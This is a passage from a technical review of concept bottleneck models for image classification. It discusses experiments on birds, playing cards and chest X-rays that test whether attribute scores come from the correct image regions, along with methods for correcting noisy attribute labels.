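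The researchers then generated 20 ordinary pictures of each bird species and kept the 33 species that an existing bird classifier recognised in all 20. They also chose 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify in real photographs with at least 90 per cent accuracy. For each combination of species and attribute, they generated 500 pictures, discarded those in which the question-answering model did not find the new attribute, and kept the 50 in which it was most confident. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the combination.

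People then checked 40 random pictures per attribute to see whether the change had worked and whether the bird otherwise still looked like its species. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes for which fewer than 90 per cent of the answers were a clear "yes", along with individual combinations of species and attribute where the change had failed or had altered too much else. The final collection has 38,400 pictures, covering 768 combinations across 33 species and 32 attributes.

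In the main example from Bader and colleagues, a CBM predicted a blue crown for the yellow-crowned Blue Jay, and all its other attribute predictions also matched those for an ordinary Blue Jay. The researchers report that CBMs trained on either class-level or image-level labels, and a variety of vision-language models, all failed to detect the new attributes reliably. They call this strong evidence that such models infer attributes from the predicted class.

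The Blue Jay example is especially clear because the crown is in full view, so the model can't be filling in a hidden part. But failing to detect yellow is a different error from reporting blue, which means citing an absent attribute. A model could miss the yellow and report neither colour, perhaps only because the crown looks odd. The detection rate for the new attribute doesn't separate these errors, so a full test should also count how often models report the old attribute.

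The selection of pictures affects how difficult the test is. Keeping only the pictures with the most confident answers should make the new attributes unusually clear, so unclear pictures are a less likely explanation for a failure. But Bader and colleagues also chose species that a classifier recognised without error in generated pictures. These may be the birds with the strongest species cues, which would make lookup more likely than for an average bird.

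The failure of models trained on image-level labels suggests that better labels may not be enough. No photograph in the training data shows a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, so a network can learn that everything that looks like a Blue Jay has a blue crown, and even careful labels will never contradict it.

The models might also struggle with synthetic pictures in general. This is less likely because the species classifier succeeds on ordinary generated birds, but recognising a species is easier than detecting a crown colour. The researchers discarded the second pictures, but these would make a useful control because they come from the same generator and show the same attribute without the Blue Jay. If a model found the yellow crown there but missed it on the Blue Jay, the synthetic style could not explain the miss.

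## Which part of the image each attribute score comes from

Covering a body part shows whether a score depends on it, but if the score barely changes, the test doesn't show what the model used instead. Several research groups have therefore tried to trace attribute scores to regions of the image. For a photograph of a whole zebra, this would show whether the "hooves" score comes from the feet or the stripes.

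### Three ways to trace a score

A saliency map gives each pixel a number for how much it affects the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score $s_j$ changes when pixel $p$ becomes slightly brighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the picture with random noise added. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline picture $x'$, changes it gradually into the real picture $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

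$$A_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt$$

The values $A_p$ add up to the difference between the real picture's score and the baseline's.

Gradients measure a pixel's importance by how much a small change to it affects the score. If either a white tail or a white breast is enough for a high "white tail" score, both can look unimportant, as in the masking tests. Integrated gradients avoids part of this problem, but its map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_p - x'_p$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black wing is assigned zero importance for the "black wings" score.

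Aysel and colleagues made attribute activation maps for the post-hoc CBM, which scores an attribute by multiplying the image's features by the attribute's direction $c_j$. The network first computes a grid of feature vectors $E(u,v)$, with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and then averages them. Multiplying by $c_j$ before averaging gives the same score:

$$s_j = c_j \cdot \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} E(u,v) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} c_j \cdot E(u,v)$$

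Each cell's contribution is therefore $c_j \cdot E(u,v)$, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a grid has two cells, with features $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the direction is $(2, -1)$. The cells contribute 5 and 0, and the score is their average, 2.5. Enlarging the grid of contributions to the size of the photograph gives the map.

This splits the score exactly between the cells, but not between parts of the photograph. The map is based on the assumption that each cell describes the area of the photograph beneath it, but in a network such as ResNet-18, a cell can draw on most or all of the image. A high value over the tail may come partly from the head. Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++, which use gradients to weight the feature grid, rely on the same assumption.

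In the local-patch model that Saralajew and colleagues used in their blurring test, each feature vector depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2 per cent of an image 224 pixels square. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for the attribute and uses the best match as the score, so the whole score comes from one patch. This method can't show which pixels within the patch mattered, and its results may not apply to ordinary concept bottleneck models, whose features depend on much more of the image.

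### Maps that cover the whole bird

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, made saliency maps for CBMs trained on the class-level bird labels. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the methods used (gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) highlighted the leg. The images came from the training set, and the models had predicted the attributes correctly.

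The same thing happened in the joint and independent versions of the CBM. In the independent version, the species error never reaches the network that predicts the attributes, so training to name the species can't be the only cause. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the maps missed their parts. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs.

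In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned such examples into a benchmark. They cropped the photographs around the birds and resized them, which made the birds similar in size. For each attribute labelled present, they made a Grad-CAM++ map and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the map's highest point. The map passed if the box contained the annotated body part. Their concept trustworthiness score is the share of maps that passed for each attribute, averaged over the attributes.

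They tested four existing kinds of CBM on eight networks. Five were convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other three were transformers, in which information can pass between distant parts of the image from the early layers on.

| Model | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| CBM with scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
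| label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |

If the pictures were 224 pixels square, as is usual for these networks, a box around a random point would contain a given body part at most 16 per cent of the time. The transformers did about as well as a random point. Their poor performance was not visible in class accuracy, which was between 77 and 82 per cent throughout. The standard CBM with the highest class accuracy, 81.5 per cent, had the lowest trustworthiness score.

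Some of these failures may come from the maps rather than the models. Huang and colleagues chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave the older CBMs their best results, but its assumption about grid cells is doubtful for convolutional networks and more so for transformers. In one case they had evidence besides the map, which peaked on a bird's underparts for "gray forehead": removing the head lowered the attribute's probability only from 86.4 to 82.7 per cent.

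Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is the averaging step, which mixes features from the whole image before the model predicts any attribute. Averaging allows a wing score to depend on the head, but it is training on class-level labels that encourages this, because any feature that identifies the species helps predict those labels.

### The concept location metric

Aysel and colleagues, who had counted how often a post-hoc CBM's top attributes were labelled present, also tested where those attributes' scores came from. Their concept location metric takes the $l$ highest-ranked attributes for a photograph and marks the most active part of each attribute's map. Let $p_r$ be the annotated centre of the body part for the attribute ranked $r$, and $\Omega_r$ the marked region. The metric is

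$$L_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{r=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}[p_r \in \Omega_r]$$

The researchers matched 89 of the 112 attributes to one of 12 body parts and left out the rest, such as overall size and colour. They marked one twelfth of the image, then a quarter, then half. The results below rank attributes by class weight times attribute score:

| Share of image marked | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Region placed at random |
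|---|---|---|---|---|
| one twelfth | 13.3% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| one quarter | 33.4% | 32.2% | 31.8% | 25% |
| one half | 59.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 50% |

The last column is the share of the image marked. The maps score only a few points higher, which a map could do just by marking some area of the bird. If the bird fills a third of the image, a region covering one twelfth of the image that always falls somewhere on the bird would contain a given part about a quarter of the time, nearly twice as often as these maps did.

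The individual maps failed in different ways. A map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and one for "blue crown" highlighted an area near the leg.

The metric marks the highest values in the map, but a negative score comes from the lowest ones, so it can mark the wrong region when an attribute ranks first because of a negative score and a negative weight. This can't explain the poor results. Ranking by score alone favours positive scores, and the top attribute still passes only 14.9, 39.2 and 54.5 per cent of the time for the three region sizes.

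### A test without saliency maps

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about maps by testing the local-patch model. They trained one version on class-level labels and another on image-level labels. They used neither species names nor body-part positions in training, so the training data did not indicate where in the image each attribute was.

The test compares the centre of the winning patch with the keypoint, a dot that marks the body part in the dataset. For attributes of paired parts, such as wings, it uses the nearest visible keypoint. If $a_i$ is the patch centre and $k_i$ the keypoint for the $i$-th of $N$ pairs of photograph and attribute, the measure is

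$$\text{PCK@0.15} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\lVert a_i - k_i\rVert}{224} < 0.15\right]$$

PCK stands for "percentage of correct keypoints". A patch counts as correct if its centre lies within about 34 pixels of the keypoint. (The main text describes the distance as a fraction of the diagonal of the box around the bird, but the formula in the appendix divides by 224, the width of the picture.)

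| Attributes of | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The model was 4.4 times as accurate for head attributes as for body attributes with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times as accurate with image-level labels. The two versions were tested on different sets of about 68,000 and 77,000 pairs, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. Overall accuracy rose only from 0.42 to 0.48 because accuracy improved for the body and wings but fell for the head.

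That loss doesn't mean image-level labels worsened the grounding of head attributes, because a model that relied on the head region for every attribute would score high on head attributes without distinguishing a crown from a throat. The 0.80 therefore partly reflects the same reliance on the head as the 0.18.

A stricter test takes two attributes with the same description but different body parts, such as "black crown" and "black wing", and checks whether each attribute's patch is closer to its own part than to the other's. A model whose patches were always on the head would be right about the crown and wrong about the wing, so it would score 0.5. The class-level version scored 0.519 and the image-level version 0.569. Image-level labels therefore moved much of the evidence away from the head, but often not to the right part.

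### Why the head stands in for the wing

Class-level labels give every image of a species the same wing attributes, so the best patch for predicting a wing attribute is the one that best identifies the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a bird's head is highly distinctive. A small patch of black feathers could come from the wing, back or tail of many species, whereas a patch with an eye and part of a bill narrows down the species much further.

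The bird's head also predicts the class-level wing label when the wing is hidden or has an unusual colour. It is less reliable for image-level labels, which in such photographs can differ from what is typical of the species. It is still useful because most birds of a species have similar wings.

These results also suggest that averaging is not the only cause of misplaced evidence. The local-patch model uses the best single patch instead of an average, yet it still used the head to score attributes of other parts when the labels were class-level.

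Localisation of tails and legs stayed poor under both kinds of label. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small, too near the edge of the bird or too fine for the grid of patches. The grid is probably not the main problem, since patch centres are only 8 pixels apart and the test allows an error of 34 pixels. A tail can be long but has only one keypoint, so a patch on the tail that is far from the keypoint counts as a miss. Even so, a randomly chosen patch would pass up to about 10 per cent of the time, and neither version did better than that for tails or legs.

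Another experiment suggests that image-level labels are not enough to make a model use the right part of the image. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) trained a model on the original workers' labels, giving less weight to uncertain ones. The model learns where to attend for each body part and predicts all of that part's attributes from there. Its strongest attention fell on the named part in 8.0 per cent of cases when it was trained without keypoints and 70.4 per cent when it was trained with them. Class accuracy rose only from 86.4 to 88.9 per cent.

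The 8.0 per cent is not comparable with the 0.46 for body attributes, because Ramachandram's test is much stricter. It accepts a peak only within one cell of the keypoint on a 32 by 32 grid, an area of about 1 per cent of the picture, whereas a circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 per cent. Ramachandram's model also learned to name the species, which could have made it rely on species cues regardless of the attribute labels.

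### Attributes the tests leave out

All these measurements work only for attributes with a definite place in the image, so Saralajew and colleagues, like Aysel and colleagues, left out size, overall shape and main colour. The tests also couldn't cover the animal attributes "timid" and "smelly".

The tests also provide little evidence about false reports of absent attributes. Huang and colleagues used only photographs labelled with the attribute in question. Saralajew and colleagues also required that the model predicted the attribute, the worker was fairly sure of the label, and the keypoint was visible. The formula for the concept location metric doesn't exclude attributes labelled absent, but the published averages don't separate them out.

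A keypoint test excludes cases like the zebra's head labelled "hooves", because a hidden part has no visible keypoint. The local-patch model could still help, because in photographs that don't show the legs, the highest-scoring patch for leg colour would show what the model used instead.

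## How labels and model design change what the scores encode

The local-patch model relied less on the bird's head when it was trained on image-level labels, so training partly determines what in the image affects a score. Researchers can study this by changing one thing between otherwise similar models, such as the labels, the size of the image patch used to compute each feature, or whether the model also learns to identify the species.

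### How well the attributes identify a species

A CBM that predicts the species only from attributes shouldn't do much better than a classifier that is given the attributes each photograph shows. To estimate how well such a classifier can do, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the workers' yes-or-no labels for the 112 attributes, without the photographs. The best one, a small neural network, was right for 37.5 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. A CBM and a concept embedding model that they trained on photographs with class-level labels reached 72.6 and 76.9 per cent.

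The type of classifier made a modest difference. When the researchers blanked out labels for parts that workers had reported as hidden, logistic regression reached 32.5 per cent accuracy, boosted decision trees 36.0 per cent and the neural network again 37.5 per cent. Keeping only the "definitely" answers lowered accuracy to about 25 per cent, because it removed nearly half of the labels.

A model that uses photographs can legitimately score above 37.5 per cent, so the figure is only a reference value. Training on many photographs can average out some of the workers' mistakes. Attribute scores can also reflect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels discard, such as whether a "red" breast is scarlet or brick-coloured. The classifiers also had only about 24 training lists per species, so more data might have improved them.

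Saralajew and colleagues therefore call 37.5 per cent the centre of a "reference band", but they do not say how wide the band is. A CBM at 73 per cent is far enough above it that the extra accuracy needs explaining.

### Recovering the species from the scores

The extra accuracy could come from information in the attribute scores or from information that bypasses them. To find out which, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model, recorded its attribute scores, and trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from those scores alone, using logistic regression. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it probably uses information that the scores don't contain. They also trained probes on the scores rounded to 0 or 1 and, for the concept embedding model, on the 16-number vectors it uses for each attribute.

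| Model | Labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept embedding model | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| concept embedding model | image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CBM | image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The concept embedding model was more accurate than a probe trained on its scores, by 7.2 percentage points with class-level labels and 15.3 with image-level labels. A probe trained on the model's vectors recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors.

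For the CBM, the gaps were 3.6 and 1.0 points. Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing these directly with the concept embedding model's gaps, because the CBM's class layer was trained with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. This caveat matters more than they suggest. An ordinary CBM predicts the species only from its scores, so its 3.6-point gap can't come from information bypassing them and more likely shows how much a probe can miss. If the probe missed as much in the concept embedding model, that would account for about half of its 7.2-point gap. The 15.3-point gap is much harder to explain this way.

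Better labels therefore made the bypass larger. Image-level labels predict the species less well, so a model that must also classify the species benefits more from storing the missing cues elsewhere.

The CBM can't store them elsewhere, and its scores still carried a lot of information about the species. Under image-level labels, the probe identified the species from rounded scores 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent from the workers' yes-or-no labels. Fine shades of colour can't explain this difference, because rounding removes them. Either the model corrected many of the workers' mistakes, or it filled in attributes typical of the species.

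Another test compared the rounded scores with the 200 class-level lists and picked the species whose list differed in the fewest attributes. For the concept embedding model trained on class-level labels, the nearest list differed in 3.9 of the 112 attributes on average and belonged to the right species 70.5 per cent of the time. The workers' labels differ from the list for the bird's own species in about 20 attributes. The comparison is loose, since another species' list may be closer to the workers' labels, but the model's output looks much more like a copied list than a description of one photograph.

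### Changing the design one part at a time

To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a model with exchangeable parts. A network turns the photograph into a grid of features, and a further layer, called a head, converts the features at each grid position $(u,v)$ into a vector $z_j(u,v)$ for attribute $j$. The model compares this vector with a learned vector $p_j$ and keeps the best match in the picture:

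$$s_j = \max_{u,v}\; \frac{z_j(u,v)\cdot p_j}{\lVert z_j(u,v)\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}$$

In every version, a linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores alone. All versions in the comparison learned from class-level labels.

| Patch behind each feature | Heads | Trained on | Attribute accuracy | Species named from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image | separate | attributes | 95.8% | 72.1% |
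| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | attributes | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | separate | attributes | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | separate | attributes | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| most or all of the image | shared | attributes | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | shared | attributes | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | attributes and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The network in the first row is a ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The patch versions use the BagNet network, and the patch version in the second row is the local-patch model from the blurring and localisation tests.

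The scores identified the species steadily less well as the patches got smaller. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the full network's scores comes from outside a local patch. Their figures for 33-pixel patches support a weaker claim, because the probe kept 43 of its 72 points. It lost more than half only with 17-pixel patches.

The model also loses legitimate evidence, because a patch of 9 pixels is too small to show the shape of a tail or a pattern across a wing. When labels are class-level, attribute accuracy can't separate this loss from the loss of illegitimate cues. A model that matched every species' attribute list perfectly would identify every species, so anything that makes the lists harder to learn tends to lower both attribute and species accuracy.

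Saralajew and colleagues listed sharing one head between all attributes as a possible source of species information, because they reasoned that shared features would encourage several attributes to fire together. In the experiment, the shared head instead made the scores less informative about the species and the attributes less accurate. They attribute this to how the model computes its scores. With a shared head, each grid position has a single vector, which can't point towards both "black wings" and "striped wings" unless the model makes the learned vectors for those attributes nearly the same. The experiment therefore shows that this type of model needs separate heads, but it provides little evidence about sharing in ordinary CBMs.

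Training on the species as well as the attributes gives the clearest result in the table. The network and the heads stayed the same, but the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the scores rose from 43 to 55 per cent, while attribute accuracy, measured against the lists that define each species, fell from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent. Better attribute detection can't explain the probe's gain, so the species training must have added other cues to the scores.

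The fall in attribute accuracy is large. Answering "no" every time would score at least 75 per cent, by the earlier estimate of how many labels are "yes". Part of the fall may come from where the cut-off between "yes" and "no" lies, but the ranking also got worse, as the chance that a photograph with an attribute scores higher than one without it dropped from 83 to 72 per cent. Joint training doesn't always reduce accuracy this much, since the jointly trained CBM in the probe experiment matched 94.8 per cent of the labels.

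The researchers suspected that the length of the feature vector also affected the scores. A standard CBM computes a score by multiplying the features by the attribute's weights, so a long feature vector can raise many scores at once. In a standard CBM that named 39.8 per cent of the birds correctly, the length of the feature vector correlated with the number of attributes at their extreme values (0.575). Holding the lengths of both the feature and weight vectors constant removed this effect, but class accuracy fell to 3.4 per cent.

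Scores can carry information about the species without using vector length. The exchangeable model does not use length in any of its versions, yet a probe could still identify the species of 72 per cent of the birds from its scores, or 65 per cent with a shared head. Saralajew and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that length carries species information, but it may have a more technical cause, such as the narrow range of scores that remains once both lengths are fixed.

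### Why the effects don't add up to shares

It would be useful to know what fraction of a CBM's accuracy comes from each source. The table can't provide this, because the effect of one change depends on the others. Going from 33-pixel patches with a shared head to a full network with separate heads raises the probe's accuracy from 20.6 to 72.1 per cent, a gain of 51.5 points. How much of the gain belongs to the wider view depends on the order of the changes:

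| Order | Gain from wider view | Gain from separate heads | Share due to wider view |
|---|---|---|---|
| wider view first | 44.0 points | 7.4 points | 86% |
| separate heads first | 29.3 points | 22.2 points | 57% |

Neither order is more correct. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test every combination and that replacing a ResNet50 with a BagNet may change more than the patch size. For instance, they didn't train the full network jointly in this design, so its 72 per cent can't be compared with the result of a jointly trained version. They treat the results as evidence of how species information enters the scores, not as an exact breakdown.

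The probe is also imperfect. For the 33-pixel version, rounding the scores raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8 to 46.0 per cent. Rounding can only remove information, so the probe must have missed some of what the unrounded scores contained.

Saralajew and colleagues find it reassuring that the most restricted version, with 33-pixel patches, separate heads and no species training, ends up near the reference value of 37.5 per cent. Its probe accuracy was 43 per cent with class-level labels and 25 per cent with image-level labels. The 25 per cent figure is the fairer comparison, because the reference test also used image-level labels, and it is 12 points below the reference. A figure near the reference also doesn't mean that the scores are grounded. The version with class-level labels often used the bird's head to score its wings and belly.

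### Playing cards with exact labels

In bird photographs, the labels contain errors, parts are hidden and many attributes occur together. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues avoided the first two problems in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) by generating pictures of playing cards in which every card labelled as present is visible. Each picture shows three cards of varying size, position and rotation on a random background. The attributes are the cards, such as "four of clubs", and the class is the hand they form in Three Card Poker.

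They made three versions with 10,000 pictures each. In the first, they drew the three cards at random from the full pack of 52. In the second, they chose cards so that the six kinds of hand were about equally common, which makes some cards appear together more often. In the third, the labels are class-level, because each kind of hand always consists of the same three cards:

| Hand | Cards | Cards found in no other hand |
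|---|---|---|
| straight flush | 2♥ 3♥ 4♥ | 2♥, 4♥ |
| three of a kind | 4♣ 4♦ 4♠ | none |
| straight | 3♥ 4♣ 5♦ | none |
| flush | 4♦ 6♦ 9♦ | 6♦, 9♦ |
| pair | 5♣ 5♦ 10♥ | 5♣ |
| high card | 4♠ 5♦ 10♥ | none |

The CBMs predicted attributes with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy on all three versions. To see which card each score came from, Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a positive or negative share of it. They then computed the proportion of the relevance on the three cards that fell on the card the attribute names, which would be a third if the relevance were spread evenly.

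With random cards and with balanced hands, most attributes had 70 to 80 per cent of their positive relevance on the right card. An ordinary network that learned only to name the hands had 30 to 40 per cent. With class-level labels, the share was low for all attributes except the four of clubs, the four of spades and the five of clubs, although the labels were all correct and the models matched almost all of them.

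Furby (2025), in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, found the same pattern in jointly trained models. He also reports that using one propagation rule for the whole network gave nearly the same map for different outputs, so he chose different rules for different layers. The maps therefore depend on the choice of rules, but that choice alone can't explain the contrast, because the same rules produced sharp maps for varied cards and poor ones for fixed hands.

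Furby and colleagues attribute the exceptions to which cards appear together. The two and four of hearts always appear together, so nothing in training distinguishes one from the other, whereas the four of clubs appears with two different pairs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the relevance for the four of diamonds was in the wrong place even though that card also appears with two different pairs.

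The last column of the table suggests a more exact explanation. The four of clubs and the four of spades are the only cards that never share a hand with a card unique to that hand. In every other case, the network can recognise the hand by its unique card and infer the rest. The maps for the "pair" hand fit this explanation, since the scores for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts both drew on the five of clubs, which appears in no other hand. The network can use the five of clubs as a cue for other cards, just as it can use a bird's head as a cue for wing colour. Because the network used the five of clubs for everything in the hand, that card's own high share doesn't show that the network detects it carefully. With only 11 attributes, though, the pattern could be partly luck.

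When the hands are fixed, a model can get a perfect score by recognising six hands. When the cards are random, the other two cards give almost no information about whether the four of clubs is present. A model that always answered "no" would be right 94 per cent of the time, but it can reach 99.9 per cent only by detecting the cards themselves, so the high accuracy on random cards is better evidence of grounded scores than the relevance maps are.

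Furby and colleagues also compared how well a card's score and its true label could predict which other cards were present. On their scale, 0 means no difference from the labels and 1 means that every score predicts all the other attributes. The results were 0.19 for balanced hands, 0.21 for random cards and 0.26 for fixed hands. The differences are small, but in the fixed-hand models the score for the four of clubs could accurately predict the six and nine of diamonds, which never appear with it.

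### Chest X-rays and the two conditions

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with labels for findings such as an enlarged heart. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and they counted uncertain findings as present. They also made class-level versions of the dataset by keeping only X-rays with the most common combination of three, four or five findings. They judged the maps against radiologists' outlines of the affected areas.

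With image-level labels, the maps differed from finding to finding, but even the best findings had just under 40 per cent of their positive relevance inside the outlines. In the class-level versions, the maps for all findings in an X-ray looked alike, and Furby gives their best figures as 20 to 30 per cent. The similarity is expected, because the findings in a class-level version always appear together, so the network does not need to distinguish them. The class-level version did better than the image-level one for "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that the network used the lung opacity area for every finding, which raises the figure for the one finding that belongs there.

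They conclude that a CBM learns meaningful attribute detectors under two conditions: the labels must be accurate, and the attributes must appear in varied combinations. The card experiment supports the second condition well, because the model trained on fixed hands failed despite exact labels. It doesn't test the first, since no version combined varied cards with wrong labels. The evidence that labels must be accurate comes from the birds and the X-rays, where label errors occur alongside other difficulties. Covering some of the random cards while keeping their labels, as with the zebra's hidden hooves, would test this condition directly.

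### Whether better labels are enough

Better labels were enough to correct the card scores. Once the combinations varied, Furby and colleagues got scores that came from the right cards without changing the CBM's design or training method. In the bird experiments, image-level labels only partly corrected which parts of the image the local-patch model used. The species could still be identified from an ordinary CBM's scores well above the reference value, and the concept embedding model's bypass doubled.

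The workers' labels don't fully meet either condition. They contain mistakes, and the attributes of real birds stay correlated however carefully someone labels them, because a photographer can only record birds that exist, whereas Furby and colleagues could deal any three cards.

The attributes also determine the class more fully for the cards than for the birds. Three cards determine the poker hand exactly, so a model that detects them needs no other cues. This may be why joint training did little harm there. Furby's jointly trained models for balanced hands still had an attribute accuracy of 99.9 per cent and placed most of their relevance on the right card. A bird's visible attributes often don't determine its species, so training a model to name the species rewards it for using other cues, as the rise from 43 to 55 per cent in the joint version suggests. Even perfect image-level labels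 would not remove that incentive unless the attribute list also became more complete or the attribute scores were learned without the species.

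## Correcting the labels and training despite label errors

The crowdworkers' image-level labels only partly corrected the bird models' scores, and Animals with Attributes has no such labels. Some researchers have tried to get better labels from people, similar photographs or vision-language models. Others have kept the existing labels and changed the training so that wrong labels do less harm. Most judged the result by accuracy and did not check whether models had stopped reporting attributes not visible in the image.

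### Labelling what is visible

The most direct remedy is to have people look at each photograph. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* for RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as "bird", "deer", "equine" and "truck". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made roughly 470,000 judgements, marking which of 18 attributes each photograph shows, including "horns", "mane", "tail" and "wheels".

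A worker then outlined the region where each attribute marked as present appears. This makes it hard to mark a hidden part as present, because a worker can't outline a tail that is out of the frame. Workers could also remove wrong marks from the earlier stage while outlining.

To qualify, workers had to label 20 photographs with known answers. They needed a precision (the share of their "yes" marks that were right) and a recall (the share of present attributes they found) of at least 0.75. A separate test for outlining required an average overlap of 0.7 with reference outlines, where overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. About 5 per cent of the photographs in the real task also had known answers. On these, precision averaged 0.81, recall 0.84 and overlap 0.745.

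Before the outlining stage, about one "yes" in five was wrong, and workers missed about one present attribute in six. Outlining can remove a wrong "yes" but can't recover a missed attribute, because workers outlined only what someone had already marked. Missed attributes are less harmful for explanations, since they may make a model too cautious, whereas a false "yes" trains it to cite something absent.

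RIVAL10's attributes also nearly determine the class. A linear classifier given only the 18 labels correctly identified the class of 93.3 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 37.5 per cent for the best classifier trained on the workers' bird labels. A model trained on RIVAL10 therefore gains less from encoding other cues in its attribute scores, although telling a ship from a frog takes far less detail than telling 200 kinds of bird apart. Moayeri and colleagues used the data mainly to study how classifiers respond to noise in the object and in the background, not to count absent attributes in explanations, though their outlines would make such a count easy.

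A blank in a label table can mean that the attribute is absent or that nobody checked. Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*, separated the two by collecting explicit "no" labels. Their dataset, Visual Attributes in the Wild, covers 620 attributes of 260,895 objects in 72,274 images. They built it in three steps:

1. They took labels from two cleaned-up versions of Visual Genome. One of these contains phrases that pick out an object in a scene. If "striped cat" picks out one of two cats, the other cat gets a "no" for "striped". This step gave 220,049 "yes" labels but only 21,799 "no" labels.
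2. They collected more labels until every plausible pair of attribute and object type had at least 50. This added 156,690 "yes" and 455,151 "no" labels.
3. For rare attributes, they looked for related object types that might also have them, such as "man" for an attribute known only from "child", and asked people to judge sample images. This added 16,239 "yes" and 57,751 "no" labels.

The resulting dataset has about 928,000 labels, more than half of them "no", but the average object has labels for only 3.56 of the 620 attributes. Pham and colleagues call complete labelling prohibitively expensive. It would have taken about 162 million judgements.

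They tested the data by measuring model accuracy, and their best model beat earlier ones by 5.7 points on the F1 score. But the model also receives the object's name, so that it can rule out combinations such as a "parked dog". A model given the name "ball" can predict "round" without detecting the shape, so its accuracy doesn't show that it detects what is in each image. Most of the attributes are colours, materials, shapes and actions, so the dataset also provides little information about hidden body parts.

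Even carefully made labels can become wrong during training. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually crop training photographs at random to make a network more robust. A crop can cut off a zebra's feet while the image keeps the label "hooves". A program could detect this and change the label if it had outlines like those in RIVAL10, but it can't tell from a plain list of attributes what the crop removed.

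### Flipping labels that disagree with similar photographs

If checking every image is impractical, a program might infer image-level labels from the class-level ones. Xu, Tsang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Image-Specific Attributes by Hyperbolic Neighborhood Graph Propagation*, assume that photographs that look alike should have the same attributes. Their method links similar photographs and flips a photograph's label if it differs from those of the photograph's neighbours.

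It starts from each photograph's features, computed by an existing network, and measures the distance between every two photographs $x_i$ and $x_j$ as

$$d(x_i,x_j)=\cosh^{-1}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x_i\rVert^2)(1-\lVert x_j\rVert^2)}\right)$$

This is a hyperbolic distance, defined for points less than 1 from the origin, and it grows rapidly towards the edge. Two points an ordinary distance of 0.1 apart have a hyperbolic distance of 0.20 if they lie at 0 and 0.1 on a line from the origin, but 1.15 if they lie at 0.85 and 0.95. Xu and colleagues chose this distance to keep similar photographs close and push unrelated ones further away. Two photographs count as neighbours unless some other photograph is closer to both of them than they are to each other.

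Suppose a photograph has $k$ neighbours at distances $h_1,\dots,h_k$, with labels $a_1,\dots,a_k$ for some attribute. Closer neighbours get more weight:

$$w_i=\frac{h_i^{-p}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_j^{-p}},\qquad z=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i a_i$$

The power $p$ is usually 1 or 2, and $z$ is the label that the neighbours lead one to expect. If the photograph's own label is $a$, its consistency with the neighbours is

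$$J=za+(1-z)(1-a)$$

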